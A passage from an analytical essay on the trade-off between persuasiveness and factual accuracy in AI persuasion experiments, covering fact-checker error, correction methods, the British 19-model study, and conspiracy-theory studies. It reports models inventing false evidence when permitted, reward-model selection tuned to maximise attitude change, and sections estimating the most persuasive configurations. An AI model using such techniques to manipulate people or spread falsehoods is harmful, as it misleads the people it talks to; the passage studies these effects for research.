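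People also make mistakes, and their error rate depends on the task. In *CANDY*, people working without help scored between 58 and 73, depending on their level of education, and those with web search scored between 69 and 86. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) compared a jury of ten language models with the majority vote of seven physicians on whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. Agreement beyond chance was 81% for the jury and 67% for a single physician, though the interval for the difference just included zero. Human annotators in *CAAFC* (2026) agreed closely (0.891 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but they only had to choose the better of two pieces of evidence and judge the claim by it. The British professionals had to find the claims in a message and then judge them, which may be why they agreed less.

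The British checker is also closely related to some of the persuaders. If both learned the same falsehood from similar training data, the checker may miss it. *CAAFC* describes a related problem in its own design, where the same three models helped to correct the test data and then served as fact-checkers on it. The paper calls this possibly circular and reports that people audited 100 of the affected examples. In the third British experiment, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o got the best accuracy scores of any persuader, as would be expected if the checker favoured models closely related to it. The validation can't show whether the checker scored this model more leniently than others, because all the validation messages came from it.

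Leniency would have to be extreme to explain the whole pattern, though. The older GPT-4o scored 88.8% and the newer one 76.2%. If the two were equally truthful, Se was 0.95 for both, and the checker missed 20% of the newer model's false claims, it would have to miss about 70% of the older model's to produce that gap. A general preference for OpenAI's models wouldn't explain the gap either, since OpenAI made both.

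Costello and colleagues used Perplexity's model as the checker so that GPT-4o would not check its own claims. A better test would have checkers from several companies rate the same sample of claims. This would show whether a condition's place on the observed front depends on the checker, since a condition could be on the front with one checker and dominated with another.

### Share or number of false claims

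A model can make more inaccurate claims even when a larger share of its claims is accurate, if it makes more claims overall. In the third experiment, the information prompt lowered the older GPT-4o's share of accurate claims by only 5 points, from about 90% to 84%, but the number of claims per conversation rose from 2.9 to 10.9. As a result, the number of inaccurate claims per conversation rose from roughly 0.3 to 1.7, while the number of accurate claims more than tripled.

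The choice between these measures can change which conditions dominate. Suppose that in condition J the model has a persuasive effect of 10 pp and makes 3 claims per conversation, 80% of them accurate. In condition K it has an effect of 11 pp and makes 20 claims, 85% of them accurate. K dominates J if accuracy is measured by the share of claims that are accurate. If it is measured by the number of false claims, neither dominates, because the model makes an average of 3 per conversation in K and 0.6 in J.

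The share of claims that are false helps a participant decide whether to believe the next claim, while the number of false claims helps a regulator estimate how many falsehoods a chatbot will spread across a million conversations. Both measures can mislead, because a model can improve the share by padding its messages with easy truths and reduce the number by making very few claims. Reporting both, along with information density, lets readers see when this happens.

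Neither measure catches a model that misleads people by selecting true claims.

### Conversations without any claims

The accuracy scores leave out conversations that contain no checkable claims. These made up about a quarter of conversations with the Llama models in the second experiment. The proportion depends heavily on the prompt. In the third experiment, only 0.3% of conversations under the information prompt had no checkable claims, compared with 26% under the other seven prompts.

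This weakens the comparison between prompts, as dropping refusals would, because whether a conversation contains a claim depends on what the model and the participant go on to say. Suppose half of the topics are well documented and half are poorly documented, and that under every prompt 85% of claims about the first half and 65% of claims about the second are accurate. The information prompt produces claims in every conversation, so its average is 75%. Another prompt produces no claims in half of the conversations about poorly documented topics, so a quarter of its conversations drop out and the rest average (0.50 × 85 + 0.25 × 65)/0.75 = 78%. The information prompt looks 3 points less accurate even though the two prompts are equally accurate on every topic.

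The bias could also run the other way, if the conversations without claims are mostly about well-documented topics. Counting those conversations as fully accurate would keep every participant in the analysis, and one could defend it because they spread no falsehoods. With 26% of conversations at 100% and the rest averaging 80%, the overall score would be 85%. This scoring would make the information prompt look worse by comparison, but it would also reward models for making no claims.

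The number of false claims per conversation doesn't have this problem. It is zero when there are no claims, so everyone stays in the analysis and the comparison remains randomized. It is therefore worth reporting even for readers who care more about the share of claims that are false.

### Correcting the machine with a small human sample

Hackenburg and colleagues used the professionals' ratings to validate the machine. Researchers can also use human ratings to correct it, with a method called prediction-powered inference. The machine rates every claim, and people rate a random sample of them. Researchers estimate the machine's bias from the average difference between the human and machine ratings in the sample, then subtract it from the machine's average rating for the full set.

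Write f for the machine's verdict on a claim and h for the human verdict, each 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

corrected accuracy = mean of f over all claims + mean of (h − f) over the human-checked claims

In the earlier hypothetical condition with obscure claims, the machine's estimate was 68%. People check 300 of the claims, chosen at random, and find that 48 claims the machine rated false are true and 12 it rated true are false. The correction is (48 − 12)/300, or 12 points, which brings the estimate back to 80%. This method doesn't require knowing Se and Sp, and the correction is right on average however inaccurate the machine is.

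A bad machine does make the result less precise. If the machine has rated so many claims that its own average has almost no sampling error, the standard error here is about 2.5 points. Using only the 300 human verdicts and ignoring the machine would give 2.3 points, so in this case the machine makes things slightly worse. A refined version gives the machine a weight, λ:

corrected accuracy = mean of h over the sample + λ × (mean of f over all claims − mean of f over the sample)

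Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 leaves out the machine ratings. With a very large number of machine ratings, the best λ is the covariance of h and f divided by the variance of f. Here the best λ is 0.44, and the standard error falls to 2.0 points, as if people had checked about 410 claims. With the better checker from the first condition (Se of 0.95), the best λ is 0.75 and the standard error is 1.5 points, equivalent to about 690 human checks.

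To measure a frontier, people need to check a sample of messages from every condition being compared. A single correction estimated across all conditions would assume that the machine fact-checker makes the same errors in each one, which is in doubt. The 198 British messages could help correct the older GPT-4o's scores if they were weighted to undo their even spread over the accuracy scale, but they couldn't correct any other model's scores.

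This is practical for large differences but takes many claims for small ones. If each of two conditions has a standard error of 2.0 points, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points. That would be enough to test whether most of the newer GPT-4o's 16-point drop is real. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 4,600 human-checked claims per condition. The numbers needed are probably higher, because these calculations treat claims as independent, and claims from the same conversation often share a topic and a source. Sampling whole conversations would account for this and match the British scores, which give each conversation equal weight.

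The method corrects the machine's scores towards human judgment, which can be wrong. Two professionals whose ratings correlate at 0.67 will often disagree about a claim, so a careful study would have both check each claim independently and a third settle any disagreement. If people also tend to reject true claims when they can't find a source, the corrected scores will still make obscure claims look less accurate than they are.

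## The British experiments with 19 models

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments to find out which changes to a model make it more persuasive, and published them in *Science* in December 2025. The experiments covered 707 political issues, and the machine fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. The researchers measured how most changes affected both persuasion and accuracy, so we can check, one change at a time, whether a gain in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. They didn't fit a frontier, and they didn't design any condition to do well on both measures.

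### What each experiment varied

In the first experiment, 29,560 participants each discussed one of ten issues with one of 13 models. Second conversations, all with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, drew on 697 issues and supplied dialogues for training later models. The second experiment (27,605 participants) applied persuasion training to two of Meta's Llama models and also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The third (19,812 participants) compared GPT-4.5, xAI's Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o, each with and without reward-model selection.

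In nearly all the persuasive conversations, the software also picked one of eight prompts at random. In about half of the conversations, the persuading model or the reward model received information about the participant, such as their initial attitude and their reasons for it. This personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasion effect on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). The published tables don't give its effect on accuracy.

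The third experiment therefore had 4 × 2 × 8 × 2 = 128 combinations of model, selection, prompt and personalization, averaging about 140 people each. That is too few to say much about any single combination, so most of the published numbers are averages over a group of conditions.

### Larger models gained on both axes

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers started with models that had received only their initial training on text, then trained them all on the same 100,000 everyday dialogues. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Here are six of the ten models tested in the first experiment.

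| Model | Computation in initial training (smallest model = 1) | Persuasion effect (pp) | Claim accuracy (share of claims, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 1 | 1.2 | 40 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 8 | 3.1 | 56 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 23 | 5.4 | 67 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 107 | 7.4 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 875 | 8.0 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 5,063 | 8.7 | 74 |

Across all the models with this training, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with increases of 1.83 pp in persuasion (1.42 to 2.25) and 5.0 points in the share of accurate claims (2.3 to 7.8). The straight-line fit does not show that accuracy gains slowed as computation increased. Accuracy rose by 26 points from the smallest model to Qwen1.5-7B, then by only 7 points as computation increased another 200-fold.

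As in the Y-model, such a pattern can occur even when there is a trade-off within each model, but it means that one model can be more persuasive than another without being less accurate.

The first experiment also allows a comparison that Hackenburg and colleagues don't discuss, between two versions of the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. One had the researchers' everyday-dialogue training, and the other had the developer's own post-training. The developer's post-training made the model both more persuasive (8.7 pp against 6.3) and more accurate (82% against 74%) than the researchers' training did. Both differences are at least three times their standard errors.

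### Developers' own models

The pattern differs among the newest commercial models. These are the third experiment's results for the models as their developers supplied them, averaged over all eight prompts.

| Model | Persuasion effect (pp) | Claim accuracy (share of claims, %) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 81.0 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 | 88.8 |

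Among OpenAI's three models, accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Grok-3 didn't follow this pattern, since it was both less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and 12 points less accurate.

The study's most striking result is the contrast between the two versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the newer version was 3.50 pp more persuasive and 12.53 points less accurate. The persuasion figure includes conversations with reward-model selection, but the accuracy figure doesn't. Excluding those conversations makes the two figures comparable and reduces the persuasion gap to 3.15 pp (2.32 to 3.99).

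Because assignment was random, we can conclude that switching versions caused both changes, but not which part of OpenAI's post-training was responsible or whether the same part caused both. The newer version may have learned to write longer, more confident replies for reasons unrelated to persuasion, and a separate change may have made it less accurate. The comparison provides no evidence that OpenAI had to accept lower accuracy to get greater persuasiveness.

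Comparisons between experiments are less trustworthy. GPT-4.5 scored 70% for accuracy in the second experiment and 81% in the third, and the August 2024 GPT-4o went from 80% to 89%. The cause isn't clear, because both experiments used the same issues and the same eight prompts, and this GPT-4o made about as many claims per conversation in each. GPT-4o was more accurate than GPT-4.5 both times. But a shift of 9 to 11 points is about as large as most of the differences between models, so pooling the experiments in one plot could make a trade-off appear or disappear.

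### Eight prompts

Seven of the prompts described a way to persuade:

- present many facts and much evidence (the information prompt);
- draw out the participant's views before arguing, which campaigners call deep canvassing;
- tell stories;
- show that other people agree;
- appeal to the participant's moral values;
- argue in the style of a parliamentary debate;
- choose freely among all of these.

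The eighth, the basic prompt, only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

The information prompt did best, scoring 2.29 pp above the basic prompt (1.84 to 2.75). Free choice scored 1.37 pp above it and the debate style 1.26 pp. Stories and showing agreement made no detectable difference, while moral appeals scored 0.78 pp below the basic prompt and deep canvassing 1.53 pp below. On the ten issues of the first conversation, the debate prompt was slightly ahead of the information prompt, though the difference is well within the error.

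Hackenburg and colleagues compare accuracy under the information prompt with accuracy under the other seven prompts combined. The next table uses the same grouping to compare persuasion, accuracy and the number of checkable claims per conversation. It covers the third experiment, including conversations with reward-model selection. Each cell lists the result for the other seven prompts first and the information prompt second.

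| Model | Persuasion effect (pp) | Claim accuracy (share of claims, %) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.5 → 10.4 | 90 → 84 | 2.9 → 10.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 82 → 72 | 8.3 → 22.3 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 → 15.4 | 78 → 62 | 9.4 → 27.8 |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 73 → 45 | 13.0 → 35.3 |

All four models became more persuasive and less accurate. This is the study's clearest evidence that one particular change raises persuasion and lowers accuracy, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random and every model showed the same result. Errors by the fact-checker could explain part of the drop in accuracy, but probably not all of it.

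The models differed widely, though, in how much accuracy they lost for each percentage point of persuasion gained: about 2 points for GPT-4.5, about 3 for the older GPT-4o, between 4 and 5 for the newer GPT-4o, and about 10 for Grok-3. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o showed no detectable difference in persuasiveness, but GPT-4.5 was 10 points more accurate. An effect of 15 pp therefore did not require accuracy as low as the newer GPT-4o's 62%.

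### Imitating persuasive dialogues

For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained the two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points (interval 3.99 to 5.80), although this training could have taught the models to repeat falsehoods that had persuaded people. Persuasion rose by 0.26 percentage points (interval −0.17 to 0.69), so a loss of even a quarter of a point is unlikely and a small gain is possible.

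The source of the dialogues probably explains the gain in accuracy. In the first experiment, GPT-4o took part in more than a quarter of the first conversations and all of the second ones, and it was the most accurate of the 13 models, so Llama was probably imitating a more accurate model. If so, the gain came from the choice of examples and might not recur with persuasive dialogues from Grok-3. It still shows that these two Llama models could become more accurate without becoming less persuasive.

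### Choosing among candidate replies

Reward-model selection uses a second model, the reward model, to pick the persuading model's replies without changing the persuading model itself. The researchers made the reward model by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. It predicts from a partial conversation how far the participant's attitude will move. At each turn of a new conversation, it chooses among 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment), all written with the same prompt.

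How much this helps depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose their true persuasiveness has a standard deviation of σ and correlates with the reward model's scores at r. If both are roughly normally distributed, choosing the top-scoring reply of k raises persuasiveness at that turn by

gain = r · σ · m_k

on average. Here m_k is the expected value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.63 for 12 draws and 1.87 for 20. Going from 12 candidates to 20 therefore improves the gain by only about 15%. Halving σ halves it.

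Selection increased the Llama models' persuasive effect by 2.32 pp (1.89 to 2.75). The small model's effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 pp, close to the 8.6 pp of the August 2024 GPT-4o in the same experiment. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 pp (1.31 to 3.13).

The same formula describes the side effect on accuracy, where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy among the candidates and r is the correlation between accuracy and the reward model's scores. Accuracy falls only if the candidates that the reward model scores highly tend to be less accurate. The Llama models' higher-scoring candidates were apparently slightly less accurate. An operator could have a fact-checker remove inaccurate candidates before the reward model chooses, but this would leave fewer candidates and might reduce the persuasion gain. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't try this, so we don't know how large any reduction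 would be.

The experiments also combined selection with fine-tuning. The two methods had no detectable interaction in their effects on persuasion, and together they raised the small model's persuasive effect from 5.9 to 9.1 pp and the large model's from 7.6 to 9.9 pp. If their effects on accuracy also add up, fine-tuning's gain of 4.89 points and selection's loss of 2.22 points give a net increase of 2.7 points in the share of accurate claims, with a standard error of about 0.7. Someone who compared only the untrained models with the models that had both kinds of training would then miss the loss from selection and conclude that persuasion training makes models more accurate.

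Selection had less effect on the developers' models. In the second experiment, it had no detectable effect on their persuasiveness (−0.08 pp). In the third, it increased persuasiveness by 0.80 pp (0.33 to 1.26), and accuracy changed by −0.30 points (−1.08 to 0.47). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training makes a model's replies more alike, leaving less variation for the reward model to select from. More similar replies correspond to a smaller σ in the formula.

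The third experiment provides only thin evidence that persuasion can increase without a loss of accuracy. The Llama models lost about 1 point of accuracy for every percentage point they gained from selection. At that rate, a gain of 0.80 pp would come with a loss of about 0.8 points, which is within the interval. The result is equally compatible with no loss of accuracy and with a loss at the Llama rate.

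### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues think that most of these changes work by getting the model to make more checkable claims. They call the number of such claims in a conversation its "information density". Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with an estimated 0.30 pp more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). They also used a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the density of every condition from its model, prompt and training. Predicted density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among the developers' models.

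GPT-4o did the counting, and its counts might reflect writing style, so the researchers repeated the analysis using participants' agreement that they had "learned a lot" from the conversation instead. The prompts that made people feel they had learned more were again more persuasive.

The researchers randomized prompts and training, which changed the density of claims, but they never randomized density itself. The information prompt also changes the tone, the structure and the use of sources. Some results fit poorly with the explanation that more claims make a model more persuasive. In the third experiment, the prompt to show that others agree produced 12 claims per conversation, against 4 for the basic prompt, but was 0.9 pp less persuasive. Grok-3 made more claims than any other model and was far from the most persuasive. For the Llama models, using a reward model to select replies added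 only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, that would explain about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain, so the reward model must have selected replies mostly for something else, unless claims persuade much more in some models than in others.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues came closer to a direct test when they compared AI and human persuaders. Their AI used the information prompt and normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words. In one condition, they limited its replies to about 51 words and made participants wait about 92 seconds, as they would for an elite debater. The AI became 4.2 pp less persuasive (2.8 to 5.5), although the conversations had about as many turns. This is good evidence that the amount a model writes affects how persuasive it is. It doesn't isolate the effect of claims, because a short reply also has less room for explanation and for answering the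 participant, and waiting may annoy people.

The researchers also coached the debaters, who afterwards made about 1.6 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 percentage points per claim, this should have increased persuasion by about 0.5 points. The estimated gain was 1.0 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, which is too wide to show whether the extra claims had any effect.

If models are more persuasive when they make more claims, AISI's suggestion that they run out of reliable facts would explain why accuracy falls. The prompt results mostly fit this explanation. Across the four models and two groups of prompts in the third experiment, accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose, from 90% at about 3 claims per conversation to 45% at about 35. The main exception is the older GPT-4o with the information prompt, which was 84% accurate with 11 claims. But more claims don't always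 mean lower accuracy. Fine-tuning made the Llama models more accurate even though it slightly increased the number of claims they made.

### Do false claims persuade better?

A model might lose accuracy because false claims persuade better, in which case removing them would make it less persuasive. Or the false claims might be a by-product of making many claims quickly. This difference greatly affects the attainable frontier, because in the second case a model could drop its false claims and remain almost as persuasive.

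Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the second experiment by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points and changed persuasion by −0.73 percentage points (interval −1.74 to 0.28). They interpreted the result as some evidence for the by-product explanation.

The fabrication arm is a weak test of whether false claims persuade better, because the instruction barely changed what the model did. With the information prompt, models in that experiment made about 9 claims per conversation, so a 2.5-point increase in the share of false claims is roughly one more false claim in every four or five conversations. If a false claim were twice as persuasive as a true one, worth 0.60 pp instead of 0.30, the fabrication arm would gain about 0.07 pp, while the standard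 error of the comparison was 0.51. The experiment therefore could not have detected even a large advantage for false claims. A better test would need a model that makes false claims when told to, perhaps using falsehoods supplied by researchers.

Their other test uses every condition. They regressed the average attitude change in each condition on its average number of claims and its average number of inaccurate claims:

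attitude change = a + b · (all claims) + c · (inaccurate claims)

Since the regression holds the total number of claims fixed, c measures the difference in persuasion when an inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one. It was negative in all four data sets, clearly so in two, meaning that inaccurate claims were associated with less persuasion than accurate ones. In the third experiment, b was 0.31 and c was −0.30, so an additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 pp more persuasion and an additional inaccurate claim with about 0.01 pp more.

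Conditions with many false claims differ from the others in many ways, so I wouldn't take the estimate literally. If it were right, the newer GPT-4o could drop the ten or so inaccurate claims it makes per conversation with the information prompt and lose about 0.1 pp of persuasion.

In the ten-issue conversations, for example, c was −3.45, probably mostly because the smallest models both get facts wrong and argue badly. The regression makes it unlikely that falsehood was a major source of persuasion in these experiments.

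In *Language models are persuasive*, a commentary on the study, Stafford (2025) also favours the by-product explanation. He compares the models' behaviour to bullshit in the philosophical sense of saying what sounds right without caring whether it is true. His summary that accuracy didn't correlate with persuasion is too strong, because the finding holds only after adjusting for the total number of claims. He also predicts that models which sacrifice accuracy will lose people's trust and therefore become less persuasive. The British experiments can't test this, since most participants had no way of learning afterwards which claims were false.

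### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a model would be if every choice were made to maximise persuasion. Picking the condition with the highest score would exaggerate this estimate. Even if all 128 combinations in the third experiment were equally persuasive, the highest-scoring one would appear more than 3 pp better than average by chance, because each has only about 140 people.

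They avoided this by cross-fitting, which keeps the data used to choose conditions apart from the data used to score them:

1. Split the conversations into several parts.
2. Leave out one part and train a random forest on the rest to predict attitude change from the experiment, model, training, prompt and personalization.
3. Use the forest to predict the persuasiveness of the conversations in the part left out, and repeat until every conversation has a prediction.
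4. Take the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and compare those participants' actual attitudes with the control group's.

A participant's own answer never influences the prediction for that participant's conversation, so a lucky result can't cause its own selection. This analysis did not include the ten-issue conversations.

The 500 conversations had a persuasion effect of 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average conversation. With 500 people, the margin of error on the 15.9 pp is roughly ±1.4 pp. Among people who initially disagreed with the statement, the effect was 26.1 pp. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average, and 30.0% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

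The 15.9 pp effect is only slightly larger than the 15.5 pp that GPT-4.5 reached with the information prompt, averaged over the other settings. Once an operator has a strong model and the right prompt, personalization and reward-model selection seem to add little. Models may be able to exceed 15.9 pp, because the forest was limited to conditions that the researchers had tested.

The 30% needs to be interpreted with even more care because the forest was used to maximize persuasion alone. It is the error rate of whatever persuaded best, and doesn't show how accurate an equally persuasive model could be. Estimating that would require searching for the most accurate conditions among those above a given persuasion effect, and preferably building some new ones.

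### The same prompt with a newer model

In July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested the information prompt with a version of GPT-5.6 on 60 of the British issues. The study used the same fact-checking models, instructions and cut-off as Hackenburg and colleagues. Of 12,681 claims, 95.7% counted as accurate. The average accuracy per conversation, the measure used for the British results, was 96.2%. With the same prompt, it was 84% for the older GPT-4o and 62% for the newer one.

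Attitudes moved by 12.6 points among participants who saw no disclosure about the chatbot. This number isn't comparable with the British persuasion effects, because it is a before-and-after change with no control group, and the researchers chose issues on which the earlier models had been especially persuasive. The result still shows that a model can produce a large shift with almost entirely accurate claims.

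It is less certain whether GPT-5.6 escapes the trade-off at very high density. The study compares its 2.0 claims per message with the British average of 0.7, but that average covers all eight prompts. With the information prompt, and at about seven messages per conversation, the newer GPT-4o made around 4 claims per message and the older one around 1.6. GPT-5.6 was therefore much more accurate than the older GPT-4o at a similar density, but nobody tested it at the density at which the newer GPT-4o did so badly. The checker also searched the web more than a year later and may have found evidence that wasn't there in 2025.

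In the new data, 284 of the 545 claims that counted as inaccurate had a rating of exactly 50, which may often mean that the checker couldn't decide. If the same happened in the British experiments in 2025, some of the measured inaccuracy was really uncertainty. But this can't easily explain the whole fall for the newer GPT-4o. Moving 16% of claims from a perfect 100 to 50 would lower the mean rating by 8 points, and the information prompt lowered it by 15, from 73 to 59.

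## Experiments that tell the model to stay truthful

The British instruction to fabricate barely lowered the model's accuracy, so that experiment couldn't test whether falsehoods help a model persuade. Costello and colleagues changed accuracy much more, in the other direction, by also telling GPT-4o to persuade only with accurate claims. When the model argued for conspiracy theories, the share of its claims that the fact-checker rated false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the model lost more than half of its persuasive effect. When it argued against conspiracy theories, any loss of persuasive effect was too small to detect.

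### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Costello and colleagues ran four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 continued, so everyone's confidence could rise or fall. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it, and everyone then rated their confidence again.

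The experiment had no control group, because people in earlier experiments who talked to a model about something else barely changed their beliefs. The results are therefore changes in belief from before the conversation to after it. People who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which a model corrected the false claims made in the first.

The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with the truth instruction.

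| Version of GPT-4o | Told to argue | Belief change towards the model's side (points) | Mean claim rating (0–100) | Claims rated false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | for | 13.6 | 65.0 | 26.5 |
| Standard | for | 11.9 | 67.5 | 22.8 |
| Standard, truth instruction | for | 4.6 | 85.6 | 5.9 |
| Without safeguards | against | 12.1 | 77.2 | 11.8 |
| Standard | against | 12.9 | 87.0 | 4.5 |
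| Standard, truth instruction | against | 11.0 | 89.9 | 4.0 |

Among the versions that argued for a theory, none dominates another. The difference between the first and second is within the margin of error, but the third differs greatly from the second in both persuasion and accuracy. Among the versions that argued against a theory, the standard one dominates the one without safeguards. When the model argued against a theory, the truth instruction lowered the persuasive effect by 1.9 points. The published intervals imply a range of −1.2 to 5.0 points for the true loss, so a moderate loss is still possible. This is also a weak test of the instruction, because the claims already averaged 87.0, leaving little room for improvement.

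The two sides probably differ because a model can find plenty of accurate evidence against a false theory but little in favor of it. The fact-checker rated 91% of the participants' theories as false and only 2% as true. AISI suggested a similar constraint for the British models, but here the shortage of accurate evidence depends on which side the model has to argue.

The comparison between the second and third studies isn't randomized. The participants in the third were 48 years old on average, against 59 in the second, though age didn't reliably predict how far people moved. The arms that argued against the theories offer a check. If the third group had simply been harder to persuade, both effects should have fallen by a similar amount. Subtracting one fall from the other gives

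(11.9 − 4.6) − (12.9 − 11.0) = 5.4 points,

with an interval of roughly 1.4 to 9.5. This removes any general difference in persuadability, but not a difference that applies only to arguments for conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues didn't preregister the third study separately and label all its results exploratory.

The prompts also differed. In the first two studies, the prompt explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. The third study's prompt dropped that permission and told the model to aim for both accuracy and persuasion, and that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. The fall from 11.9 to 4.6 points is the combined effect of the two changes. Adding a truth instruction to an ordinary persuasion prompt, which says nothing about inventing evidence, might produce a smaller fall.

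### Refusals and weaker arguments

With the truth instruction, GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, compared with about 3% without the instruction. Often it began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations, so they lowered the overall average more than refusals that leave belief unchanged.

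In the other 85.2%, the model kept 64% of the standard version's effect, or about 7.6 points. Combining the two groups gives 0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.3 points, close to the measured 4.6. On these numbers, about 4.3 points of the 7.3-point fall came from weaker persuasion when the model did argue for the theory, and about 3 from conversations in which it didn't, although Costello and colleagues attribute the fall largely to refusals.

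To reduce the bias from dropping refusals, the researchers worked out for each conversation in the third study whether the model would also have complied with the opposite instruction. They then compared conversations in which it argued for a theory with those in which it argued against one but would have argued for it if told to. Arguing for the theory was 3.1 points less effective (0.1 to 6.1), so accurate arguments for these mostly false theories were weaker than accurate arguments against them, though the interval only just excludes zero.

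Unlike the British information prompt, the truth instruction changed accuracy while leaving information density almost the same, at least when averaged over both sides. Conversations averaged about 1,250 words in both the second and third studies, with 12.6 relevant checkable claims in one and 12.0 in the other.

One result fits poorly with the obvious explanation for the weaker persuasion, that the model lost its invented evidence. Among the conversations in which the model had to argue for the theory, Costello and colleagues picked out the quarter whose claims were rated most accurate on average. With the standard version, belief in this quarter rose by 11.5 points, about as much as in all such conversations. If false claims had caused most of the persuasion, these conversations should have persuaded less. With the truth instruction, belief in the most accurate quarter rose by only 5.1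 points.

That suggests the instruction changed something besides accuracy, perhaps how forcefully the model argued. But nobody assigned which conversations would be accurate. Some theories have more real evidence behind them, and a model arguing for those can be both more accurate and more convincing, which would hide any loss of persuasiveness caused by accuracy. The averages are also imprecise because each of these two groups has fewer than 100 conversations.

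### Four newer models

In the fourth study, 1,272 people each talked to one of four newer models. The prompts again allowed invented evidence, so any restraint came from the models' training. These are the results when the researchers told the models to argue for the theory.

| Model | Belief change towards the theory (points, 95% interval) | Claims rated false (%) | Conversations in which it argued for the theory (%) |
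|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) | 40.7 | 97 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) | 82.1 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) | 88.6 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 (−17.4 to −10.6) | 3.6 | 21 |

By these estimates, Claude dominates Grok and Gemini, because it moved people further and its rate of false claims was less than half of theirs. Its lead over Grok in persuasion is 2.3 points, well within the error (−2.6 to 7.2). Its lead over Gemini is 7.1 points (1.1 to 13.1), but refusals may explain much of it. If the conversations in which Gemini didn't comply moved people 14 points the other way, as GPT-5.2's did on average, Gemini's effect in the rest was about 20 points. The gap in accuracy is large compared with the sampling error. Among the models that mostly complied, those with a higher share of false claims weren't more persuasive.

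These models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show what would happen if Grok became more truthful. Adding the standard GPT-4o from the second study would also change the pattern. With the same permission to invent, it made false claims 22.8% of the time and moved people by 11.9 points, so it was more truthful and less persuasive than all three. The newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation, which could explain part of their advantage in persuasion.

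The false-claim share is the percentage rated below 40 among checkable claims that support the side the model was told to argue. These claims include sentences that just state the theory, as well as evidence for it, so a model that argues for a false theory will make some false claims almost by definition. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. Its false-claim share of 3.6% covers only what it said in the theory's favour, presumably including points it conceded before rebutting them.

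GPT-5.2 has the lowest share of false claims, so no other model in the table dominates it. But because it mostly declined the task, its point doesn't show how much persuasiveness a model loses by being accurate. A truthful model that tried to make the best honest case for each theory would be at a different point.

The choice of outcome also matters, because a plot based on what people would post would put the false side much lower than one based on private belief. Costello and colleagues asked participants in this study to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post in favour of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the models argued against it. It rose by only 8.8 points after Claude argued for it and 8.5 points after Grok did, and neither rise was clearly different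 from zero.

### Taking the facts away

An operator could also try to avoid false claims by having the model make fewer factual claims. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested a similar approach before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In their ordinary prompt, they instructed the model to make a respectful, fact-based case for one of two leading candidates. In the no-facts prompt, they instructed it to stay general and avoid facts, evidence and reasoned argument. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100.

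With the ordinary prompt, people in Canada who had talked to opposing advocates ended up 10.0 points further apart than expected from their initial preferences, compared with 4.2 points with the no-facts prompt. The figures for Poland were 9.9 and 2.2 points. Each figure combines the effects of two opposing advocates, so a single advocate's effect is about half as large.

The no-facts prompt didn't improve accuracy. The mean accuracy rating of the models' messages fell from 80.7 to 75.9 in Canada, and in Poland it changed by −0.9 points (−2.2 to 0.3). By these estimates, the ordinary prompt produced more persuasive and more accurate messages in both countries. A vague claim that a candidate has a proven record can still be wrong, and it gives the listener less reason to change her mind. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the loss in persuasion came from the missing facts, because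 the same prompt also banned reasoned argument.

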